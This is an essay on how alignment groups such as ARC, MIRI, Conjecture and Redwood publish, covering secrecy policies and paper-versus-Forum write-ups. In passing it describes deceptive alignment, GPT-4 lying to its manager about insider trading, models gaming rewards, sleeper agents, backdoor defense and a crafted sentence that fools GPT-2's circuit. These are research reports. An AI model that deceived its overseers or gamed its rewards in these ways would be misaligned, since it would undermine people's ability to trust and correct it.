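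ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), came out in October 2024. It studies how to estimate the chance that a model will do something too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Wu and Hilton used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as the next one. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

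One approach was to search for inputs that made the token more likely, then correct the result for the bias this search introduced. Another used the presumption of independence. It split the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so a sample of *n* real inputs yielded *n*² artificial ones.

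Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the search was generally the better of the two. Wu and Hilton still wanted to develop the alternative, because a search works only if it can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Redwood's adversarial training had the same limitation. ICLR accepted the paper for 2025, and other researchers have since taken up the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes breaking the rare event into a chain of less rare ones, along with a better way to score the estimates.

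By October 2025 ARC had a more definite goal, which Hilton described in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Whenever researchers can estimate something by running a model on random inputs, ARC wanted them to be able to do at least as well by analysing the model's structure. This could matter a lot for rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million, you would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to see it happen once, but only a few million to estimate each failure separately and multiply the results.

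Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one simple kind of neural network with random weights. Their algorithm never runs the network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the network's activity, how its parts vary together, and further corrections. If *n* is the number of neurons in a layer and ε is the acceptable error, then apart from constant factors the two methods take

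sampling: n² / ε²

ARC's algorithm: n / ε²

The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and certain simple activation functions, and requires a small enough ε. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

These networks are untrained, so the result is far from a test for deceptive alignment. ARC compares it to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, updating the estimate as a network learns, to be much harder. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC also acknowledges that its algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because it made little effort to optimise the code.

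### ARC's publication record

ARC's blog index had four pages on 12 November 2026, with seven posts to a page, or about 28 posts since the 2021 report. They announce at least five research papers, including one on hidden triggers in models, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. If you then look for each paper in conference proceedings, you get this record:

| Date | Work | Main content | Form |
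|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Report on eliciting latent knowledge | A problem and ways that solutions could fail | Online document |
| 2022 | Christiano and colleagues | A framework and an open problem | Preprint |
| 2024 | Paper on backdoors | Theorems | Accepted at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science |
| 2024 | *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | A proposed requirement for estimators | Preprint |
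| 2024 | Wu and Hilton | Experiments | Accepted at ICLR |
| 2026 | Wu and colleagues | Theorems and experiments | Preprint |

Evans's group, by comparison, had seven papers accepted at main conferences in less than three years, though with many outside collaborators.

### Was there anything to publish?

The simplest explanation is that ARC had no finished result for most of this period. Both papers that passed review contain theorems or experiments, while the 2022 and 2024 papers that remained preprints are mostly proposals for what a future theory should look like.

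Important parts of the agenda are still in that condition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view of the agenda, ARC's Mike Winer writes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it wants. He also says that nobody has turned the idea of detecting when a model reaches a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture. That was the problem in the vault, so almost five years after the report, ARC still can't state its original hope in a form that a referee could check.

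A clear target seems to have helped. ARC had described a version of the 2026 algorithm in an appendix to the 2022 paper, but says it didn't find the details that made the algorithm work until after it decided to compete with sampling. The new target also changed how ARC runs contests. In 2022 its researchers had to judge each entry by looking for a counterexample. In June 2026 *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 for better estimation algorithms, scored on their average error.

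Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. An agenda that can be shown to fail that quickly should produce more publishable results, including negative ones, than the builder and breaker game did.

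Still, the lack of theorems can't explain why ARC left the 2021 report as a Google document. ARC could have posted a problem statement as a preprint, as it did a year later.

### Venues and reviewers

Researchers who want a journal for alignment blame the existing venues. In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel say that some work needs more careful assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on a standard test. In a later post, they add that people at traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature.

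ARC's record only partly supports this. ITCS and ICLR accepted its papers when they contained theorems or experiments. A journal can publish even informal reasoning about mathematics. For example, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers published an essay in *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy* on why mathematicians believe some unproved statements. ARC discussed the essay on its blog and developed its own related conjecture. The gap is probably more serious for work like the 2021 report, which mostly describes plausible failures.

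MacKinlay and Riedel also mention a shortage of suitable reviewers, and the evidence for this is stronger. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, wrote one of the most detailed public critiques of its agenda. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, one participant doubted that ARC's method would reliably explain a model's scheming, since scheming may not affect the model's performance in training. Few outsiders know the agenda well enough to raise such a specific objection.

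An editor would have trouble finding reviewers who understand ARC's aims and have no connection to ARC, because the people who know its work are often already involved. ARC thanked Riedel and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, for comments on its 2026 blog post about random networks. Riedel is now a managing editor of the new journal, and Irving and Christiano are among its advisers.

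This matters less for ARC's recent work, because a mathematician can check a theorem about random networks without knowing anything about alignment. Winer says ARC can now give separate problems to academics in different fields. Academic interest also seems to be growing. The AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project. It funded 60, including work in mathematics and learning theory.

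### Do funders make papers unnecessary?

A theory group can survive without many papers if its funders read its drafts and follow the research closely enough to judge it without conference reviews. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board while he was helping to run Open Philanthropy. He entered the 2022 contest, and ARC said his proposals would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible.

But Redwood, FAR.AI, Apollo and Evans's group also received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and most of them published more formal papers than ARC. Having informed funders may have allowed ARC to spend years on an unfinished theory, but it doesn't explain why ARC had so little to submit. The difference in the type of research explains this better.

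ARC's staff may feel more pressure to publish than ARC does, since they will need papers if they later apply to a university. Programmes that train new theorists have to allow for slow results. MATS expects its theory fellows to produce something concrete, such as a paper or a technical report, but says many will still be refining their results after the programme ends.

### New places for theory

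Two new venues are meant to fill the gap. ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment, began in 2024, and its 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, published proceedings. The organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, they also offered one reviewer another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. They put the total cost of reviewing at about $850 per paper.

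The Alignment Journal reprinted three of these abstracts. One paper shows when wide random networks behave like random functions, which would make them a good place to test ARC's conjecture about unexplained coincidences in computations. The reviewer called this a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Another, by Abram Demski, is about when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose to keep following it. Its reviewer warned that the proofs might disappoint readers who want new mathematics, because the paper's value lies in making concepts precise. The third models why general abilities might appear suddenly as AI models grow.

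The Alignment Journal grew partly out of this experiment. It plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and to publish a reviewer abstract with every article. When it announced its editors in 2026, it was still inviting its first manuscripts and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The Alignment Journal's rules would suit some of the work that theory groups have found hard to publish. The journal invites negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason, and accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". But it rejects research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and every submission must already be on a recognised preprint server. ARC's 2021 report might meet the standard for conceptual work, but it could not have been submitted as a Google document.

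## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default?

In November 2018, after several years of publishing theoretical papers, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research internal. MIRI chose this policy deliberately, whereas ARC published few formal papers mainly because it had few finished results.

### What MIRI published before 2018

MIRI published its first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. Standard theories of decision-making usually treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player outside the board. A real AI system would have to reason about itself and about the much larger world it was part of. MIRI wanted to work out the mathematics of such agents.

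MIRI presented some of its results at academic events. A 2015 workshop paper discussed "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A 2016 conference paper was about agents that have to predict other agents as capable as themselves. MIRI presented a decision theory paper at a philosophy workshop in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted it.

The best-known result is "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so it can't describe somebody who is unsure about a distant digit of pi. "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner updates its prices as it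 finds more proofs. The prices are reasonable if no trader with a fairly fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner always priced the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 at 20 cents, a trader could keep profiting by selling that contract for one digit after another, because only about a tenth of them would pay out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents until the reasoner has time to calculate the digit. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

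Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did not expect engineers to use "Logical Induction". Soares (2018) valued the paper as an example of "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any sensible theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts.

### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it set up a review of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016), the technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research. They also agreed that it was unlikely to help if developers built transformative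 AI through deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, this objection looks stronger because the leading AI systems all use deep learning.

MIRI staff later pointed out that the review omitted the only paper MIRI had submitted that was written mainly for academics, which was about agents predicting each other. The omission could have made MIRI's work look less polished, but it doesn't answer the objection about deep learning.

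Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early and its research might improve. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. The next year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) mentions doubts about the approach and difficulty judging its technical quality as reasons the first grant had been so small.

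### The rule and the reasons for it

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme, which Soares described only in outline. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI other than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. The new foundation was meant to make a system easier to understand and align from the start. Researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, so MIRI needed engineers as well as mathematicians.

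Under the new rule, MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

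The reason that got the most attention was that publishing could do harm. To align a powerful AI system, researchers may need to understand how it comes to pursue a goal effectively. But the same understanding could help others build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

Soares compared the ideas MIRI might find to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the result more reliable but the calculation no faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and the consequences might take years to appear. Publishing a result was also irreversible, while a withheld result could still be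 released later.

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. He and others had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet checked whether those ideas might be dangerous. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The rule let them discuss an idea with colleagues and worry about its safety only if they wanted to publish it.

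Soares's other reasons were more ordinary. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders took time. He compared the research to the notebooks of physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the ideas into a few equations. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. Soares also knew of no AI venue that would welcome a paper whose main message was that its authors were a little less confused than before. A similar complaint is behind the new Alignment Journal.

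Soares expected the policy to have "substantial" drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge whether they were suitable, get useful criticism and raise money. Other researchers would also miss ideas that could have helped them. He said he was explaining his own thinking, not trying to persuade every reasonable person to adopt the same policy.

### What MIRI still published

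The rule had exceptions from the start, the most important being for Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI as a researcher after an internship at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his work would be public by default, because he thought collaborating with both safety researchers and the wider machine-learning field was important. He would still check results for possible harm before publishing them.

Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others had already published the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" on both arXiv and the Forum. It is about deceptive alignment and, more generally, what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Evolution is the usual analogy for how such a model could end up with the wrong goal. It selected people for passing on their genes, but they developed goals of their own and invented birth control.

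The paper divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving the training process an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means making sure the model's own goal matches that objective. A developer could solve outer alignment and still fail at inner alignment, and deceptive alignment is the worst such failure the paper describes. Hubinger and his co-authors expected models to learn this kind of search more often when a task varies too much for simple fixed rules.

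The paper contains no experiments, and in 2019 nobody had a model on which to test its central claim properly. But it defined terms and set out conditions that other researchers could build on. Apollo could not have based an agenda on the paper if MIRI had kept it internal.

MIRI's other researchers also continued to publish. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlights Garrabrant's new framework for describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities being considered. One paper by Kosoy and a co-author appeared in a logic journal. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

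### From research to campaigning

The undisclosed programme was MIRI's main focus for about four years. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their priority, partly because it was moving too slowly. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of it.

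MIRI then spent about two years looking for something better. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave his personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He thought much more highly of the older, public research on agents.

By 2024 MIRI had given up on technical research as its main route to safety. It put policy, communication and governance research ahead of technical alignment, and set out to convince major governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). It hired writers and started a technical governance team (Stewart, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Several former MIRI researchers who wanted to continue the work on agents formed a network. One of them said in the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the network had received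 little funding and that the field still had no institutional home.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. By mid-2026 its writers were posting news and commentary about AI every day, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's site were all about policy or public warnings.

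MIRI has also returned to academic venues. Its governance team prepared six papers for a workshop at ICML in 2026, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, appeared in conference proceedings. The old reasons for secrecy hardly apply to this work, because a treaty proposal doesn't help anyone train a stronger model. Governments also need to be able to read the proposal for it to be useful.

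### What can outsiders judge?

Outsiders can judge MIRI's public papers and see roughly how much it spent. Its spending was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and peaked in 2020, when its team was largest. Outsiders can probably also believe that the undisclosed programme failed, since an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

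Outsiders can't tell whether the programme came close to working or whether a different team should try again. MIRI was right to hide any dangerous idea it found, but outsiders don't know whether it found one, so they can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after the announcement. In February 2019, three months later, it awarded another $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020. Soares's fear about money was therefore wrong at first, at least for MIRI's largest donors. But Open Philanthropy could not have repeated its 2016 review on results that outside reviewers weren't allowed to read, so it had to rely much more on trust.

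Smaller donors are less willing to do that. During the 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and costs. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the general type, the hours spent and whether the project was still running. Sabien replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why MIRI didn't publish complete lists. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and he accepted that some donors would prefer to give elsewhere. His candid answer shows that much of what outsiders can't see has nothing to do with dangerous ideas. The suggested list would have revealed very little that could help a competitor.

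### Conjecture's narrower policy

Conjecture, the company behind the early report on sparse autoencoders, tried to restrict dangerous information without closing most of its research. An "infohazard" is information that could cause harm if it spread, but Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of human-level AI, such as code or theories that make networks train faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in some techniques that others had published, because that interest could draw attention to them.

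Each project had one of three labels:

| Label | Who could know | How it could become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator had to agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood | Everyone on the project had to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Conjecture limited secrets to small groups for a simple mathematical reason. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

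chance that nobody leaks it = pⁿ

With 30 people who are each 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them prove reliable is only 21 per cent. Even if each is 99 per cent reliable, it is 74 per cent.

In practice, Conjecture's policy was closer to MIRI's than the labels suggest. Conjecture planned to make any new project secret by default if it could conceivably improve AI capabilities. Anyone could ask for secrecy, but making a project public required several people's consent. A commenter on the Forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* predicted that consulting outsiders would take months, and worried that Leahy, as the only person with access to every secret, would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

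Still, the labels let Conjecture keep some projects more secret than others. Five months after announcing the policy, it published the unfinished sparse autoencoder report. It was more secretive about its next agenda, on AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, and outside critics complained that they could not tell whether the plan was feasible. Leahy has since moved into campaigning, as MIRI did. He led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

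### Which reasons apply to experiments?

Some empirical safety research does risk speeding up AI. Christiano and others developed training on human ratings partly to align AI systems, and companies later used it to make chatbots much more useful. A group that finds a better training method should therefore think about who else will use it. But most of the experiments in this history test or explain models that already exist. Showing that GPT-4 will lie to its manager about insider trading doesn't tell anybody how to build a better model. For such work, it makes more sense to check each result before release, as Hubinger did, than to keep everything private by default.

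MIRI's broader rule depended on its view that safe AI needed new foundations, and that these might be powerful enough to change AI research in general. It also assumed there was time for those foundations to influence AI development. Soares acknowledged that the danger mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little chance to affect how developers got there, but in 2018 he didn't want to rely on that. By autumn 2023, the median answer in a poll of most MIRI researchers was that human-level AI was nine years away. On Soares's reasoning, this part of the case for secrecy had weakened.

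The claim that unfinished ideas are of little use to others is even less convincing for experiments than for theory, because researchers can reuse data, code and failed methods straight away. It isn't clearly true of theory either, since EleutherAI took a problem to test from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

Privacy may well help people think, whatever they work on. The evidence for this is mostly what MIRI's researchers said about their own retreats. EleutherAI's volunteers reported that they shared rough ideas easily in public channels, so privacy probably helps some people more than others. But a team can work privately for a few months and then publish, as Evans's group does, which makes this a better reason to delay publication than to keep work secret permanently.

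### The cost in recruits and feedback

MIRI kept hiring under the rule, and its team was largest two years later. The rule may have done more harm to the people MIRI hired, because those who worked on the undisclosed programme and then left had little they could show another employer. When Hubinger announced that he would keep publishing, one commenter welcomed it and quoted advice to a friend who was looking for alignment jobs. According to the advice, people with the wrong secret find it so hard not to leak it that they stop discussing their ideas with outsiders.

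The loss of feedback was probably more serious. Readers of Redwood's announcement about its injury filter quickly found faults that Redwood later corrected. MIRI's undisclosed programme had no such readers. Outside criticism might not have saved it, and ARC's more open theoretical work has also been slow. But critics could have helped determine whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had just carried it out badly, which Soares couldn't tell in 2020. MIRI does not appear to have released the technical details since, so anyone who has a similar idea today may have to repeat the work to find out.

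## How is one result written for two readerships?

A group that wants to reach both Forum readers and conference reviewers usually writes up its result twice. The two versions have the same main finding and often the same figures, but can differ in which experiments and doubts they include and in the reasons given for why the work matters. For example, a study of how small language models track something they can't observe began as a Forum post in April 2024 and became a NeurIPS paper that December.

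### Keeping track of a hidden state

In the post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai (2024) asks what structure a language model develops when trained to predict the next token. Shai explains the idea with a machine that prints 0s and 1s and has three hidden states. It prints 0 in the first state, 1 in the second, and either digit at random in the third, then returns to the first, so its output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit.

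Suppose you know these rules but start watching at an arbitrary moment, when each state is equally likely, and you see a 1. The second state always prints a 1 and the third does so half the time, so the machine was twice as likely to have been in the second. It has since moved one step, so it is now in the third state with probability two-thirds and in the first with probability one-third. If it then prints another 1, it must have been in the third state, because the first prints only 0s, and from then on you know its state exactly.

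Each update follows the same rule:

new belief in *j* = Σᵢ (old belief in *i* × chance that *i* prints the digit and moves to *j*) ÷ chance of seeing the digit

Applying it to a few short strings gives:

| Digits seen | Belief in first, second and third state | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
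| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before you have seen any digits, after a 1 then a 0, and after a 0 then a 1. But the odds for the digit after that differ in each case. A model that learned only what it needs to predict the next digit could treat all three cases alike. Computational mechanics, a theory developed to study prediction in chaotic systems, implies that an ideal predictor must distinguish them, because the difference will affect a later prediction.

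You can plot three probabilities that add up to one as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Shai and four collaborators chose another machine, with three states and three letters, for which the possible beliefs about its state form a fractal (a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the machine's output. Then they fitted a linear formula to convert the 64 numbers in the network's last layer into the three correct probabilities. The resulting points closely resembled the fractal. The team had predicted this intricate shape from theory, so a coincidence is unlikely.

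### What changed on the way to NeurIPS

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint with the same title on 24 May, about five weeks after the Forum post. Its most important addition was an experiment with a machine that prints two random digits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this machine, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next digit.

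In the NeurIPS version, Shai, Marzen and colleagues measured the distances between the network's internal representations of these beliefs. These distances closely matched those between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not those between the next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that isn't needed to predict the next digit.

The experiment in the Forum post could not have shown this, because next-letter predictions for the three-letter machine also matched the network's distances well. Shai still claimed in the post that transformers track more than the next token, and mentioned other experiments only briefly, under limitations. About 600 days later, Shai publicly reviewed the post and named the missing experiment as the most concrete thing to change. The paper is therefore much more convincing than the post on the most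 interesting claim.

The other differences look like this:

| Part | Forum post | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | A question about what training builds into a model, then a list of reasons to be excited | The same question, then a promise of a "rigorous and concrete theoretical framework" |
| Threat model | None, though the planned next steps include situational awareness and "sleeper agents" (models with hidden triggers) | None |
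| Vocabulary | A story about waking up and seeing a 1, with the update rule left as an exercise | Matrices, with the update rule as the first equation |
| Related work | A short reading list and links to related Forum agendas | 33 references and an appendix on earlier work |
| Baselines and controls | Snapshots from training, and a shuffled version of the data in a footnote | Both of these, a test on held-out data, and a comparison of layers |
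| Confidence | "This is surprising!" | "Compelling evidence" for the central claim |
| Limitations | Five, including the small size of the test and the lack of evidence about how the network updates its beliefs | A longer list, which adds that realistic data would involve too many beliefs for the network to store uncompressed |
| Afterwards | Follow-up posts, a hackathon and Shai's own review | Anonymous reviewers, then a poster session |

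Several of these changes came after the May preprint, which had only 16 references and no section on related work. The team also corrected a small error about the size of its test machines and toned down a general statement about transformers. In May they wrote that a condition "seems" to hold for the best possible predictor, and in the final version they called it a hypothesis. Reviewers may have asked for some of these changes, but not for the second experiment, which was already in the preprint. The prospect of review may still have encouraged the team to include it.

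The Forum post also led to new evidence for the paper, because Shai had used it to announce a hackathon. One participant found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. The preprint had only predicted that the geometry would appear in other kinds of network. Another participant built a network by hand that solved the second task perfectly without arranging its beliefs in this linear way. Shai and colleagues cite both results. The hand-built network makes the main finding more interesting, because it means a network could do the task without the structure that training produced.

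### Redwood's lessons from the circuit study

Redwood wrote its Forum post about the GPT-2 circuit as a companion to the paper, so the post could leave most of the evidence to the paper and focus on what the team had learned. The post and the paper give different reasons for choosing the task, in which GPT-2 had to work out that Mary, not John, receives the drink.

In the paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that the task was "linguistically meaningful" and that a simple algorithm could solve it. In the post, the team wrote that they chose the task largely because it would be easy to interpret. They called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They thought the task probably didn't reflect how hard interpretability is in general, and suspected that most behaviours depend on huge numbers of small correlations spread across a model. The paper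 makes a more hopeful comparison with model organisms in biology, which have led to discoveries about other species.

The post also describes a mistake that a reader could easily make when applying the method to another task. To test whether a circuit is enough to do the task, researchers switch off everything else by replacing each part's output with an average. The team first averaged over sentences like the ones in the test, all of which repeated a name. The average no longer showed which name was repeated, but it still showed that one was. Switching off the heads that detect repetition therefore changed little, and those heads looked unimportant. The team fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names. The paper explains why this choice is right but doesn't mention the earlier mistake.

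In the post, the team also questions whether there is a single circuit. It had generated its sentences from 15 templates and averaged the results. The strength of the model's preference for the right name varied by about 40 per cent around its mean, and nobody had a good explanation. The team thought the model probably used a slightly different circuit for each template, and that it had found the one most active overall. The main text of the paper has no equivalent warning.

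One advantage of the paper is its comparison with a simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and those that make the right answer less likely. With the rest of the model switched off, the simpler circuit's average preference for the right name differed from the whole model's by only 0.1, against 0.46 for the team's own circuit. On this test alone, the simpler circuit looks better. It did worse when the team removed further parts at random or by type, which is why Wang and colleagues wanted more than one test. But a deliberate search for the worst parts to remove exposed large gaps in both circuits.

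The team put its knowledge of the circuit to practical use by writing sentences that also mention Mary twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. In both the paper and the post, the team admits that it could have found this trick without the circuit, but only the post mentions that it took one of them about an hour of thought.

### Comments and reviews

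Forum readers and conference reviewers noticed different problems with the circuit study. One Forum reader pointed out that an example sentence repeated the wrong name, and the team corrected it. The reader also asked whether the circuit was incomplete. A team member agreed that it was and suggested that the object in the sentence might matter, since John could give a bone to a dog but would be more likely to give a kiss to a person.

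A critical ICLR reviewer found a more basic problem, according to a researcher who helped with the team's reply. The paper defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the team mainly measured whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". The model almost always did, yet it gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49 per cent. The programme chairs also asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and told the team to justify or tone down several claims.

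Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's lead researchers, later described the most serious test in a comment on the Forum post. He had applied causal scrubbing, Redwood's newer method for checking explanations. The paper had reported that the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Under causal scrubbing, the figure was about 50 per cent, and it fell to 22 per cent when Variengien allowed fewer routes through the network. The results varied widely between sentences. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

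### Advice on writing for each audience

Neel Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers, published a guide to writing them in 2025. He thinks a paper should make one to three specific claims, with strong evidence for each, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Everything else should support those claims or go into an appendix. He recommends starting with a few bullet points, expanding them into an outline and only then writing prose, with feedback at each stage. He half-jokingly suggests spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and the rest of the paper, since most people read only the early parts.

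This advice helps explain why the lessons in Redwood's post were missing from the paper. An account of a wrong average, however useful, doesn't support a claim about how GPT-2 completes a sentence. Nanda acknowledges that a researcher looking for a good story may ignore results that don't fit, and he advises authors to search actively for flaws and state limitations clearly.

For conference papers, Nanda advises researchers to do the best science possible for most of the project and package it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can undo it before posting the preprint. Preprint readers then get the better version, but the preprint and the conference version may differ on purpose. Nanda admired the circuit paper but found it hard to read, and guessed that efforts to satisfy peer reviewers had made it worse.

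A Google DeepMind researcher said in a Forum discussion that the company's safety researchers post most informal work straight to the Forum, because a separate website would mainly help the company's reputation. The researcher described the team's blog as being for safety researchers who don't have time to read a whole paper. For one paper, on models that learn to game their rewards, the team wrote a Forum post for people heavily involved in the safety of advanced AI and a blog post for machine-learning researchers with some interest in the subject.

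### How much extra work is it?

The anonymous critics who urged Redwood to publish more estimated from their own experience that writing up results takes perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of a project's time. They reported that Redwood paid junior and mid-level research engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year. On those figures, the write-up for a six-month project with four such engineers takes about 2.4 to 4.8 months of one person's time and costs $30,000 to $100,000 in salaries.

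That is the effort needed for the first full account, which a team may need anyway to brief new members and get detailed feedback. A second account should take less work if it can reuse the figures and analysis. Shai's team took about five weeks to get from post to preprint. One person working full-time for those weeks would have added about 5 per cent to the total work on the six-month project in the example. The true figure could be lower, since perhaps nobody worked on the conversion full-time, or higher, since several of the paper's five authors may have worked on it.

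Much of that effort probably went into research as well as rewriting, because the preprint has a second experiment that the post lacks. Converting a paper into a post probably takes less work, since the authors already have the results and mainly have to decide what else readers should know. The estimate also excludes the work of answering reviewers and revising after submission. For *Nature*, Evans's group rewrote every section of its paper on emergent misalignment and added experiments.

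### When the versions disagree

Two accounts of one study can easily contradict each other. The network in Shai's post has four attention heads per layer, while the network in both versions of the paper has one. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but somebody repeating the experiment from the post might build the wrong network. In the abstract on the ICLR website, Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 28 heads for a task that "requires logical reasoning". Their preprint describes 26 heads and a "simple natural language task". The preprint's description of the task is more cautious, but a reader who finds only the conference page won't see it.

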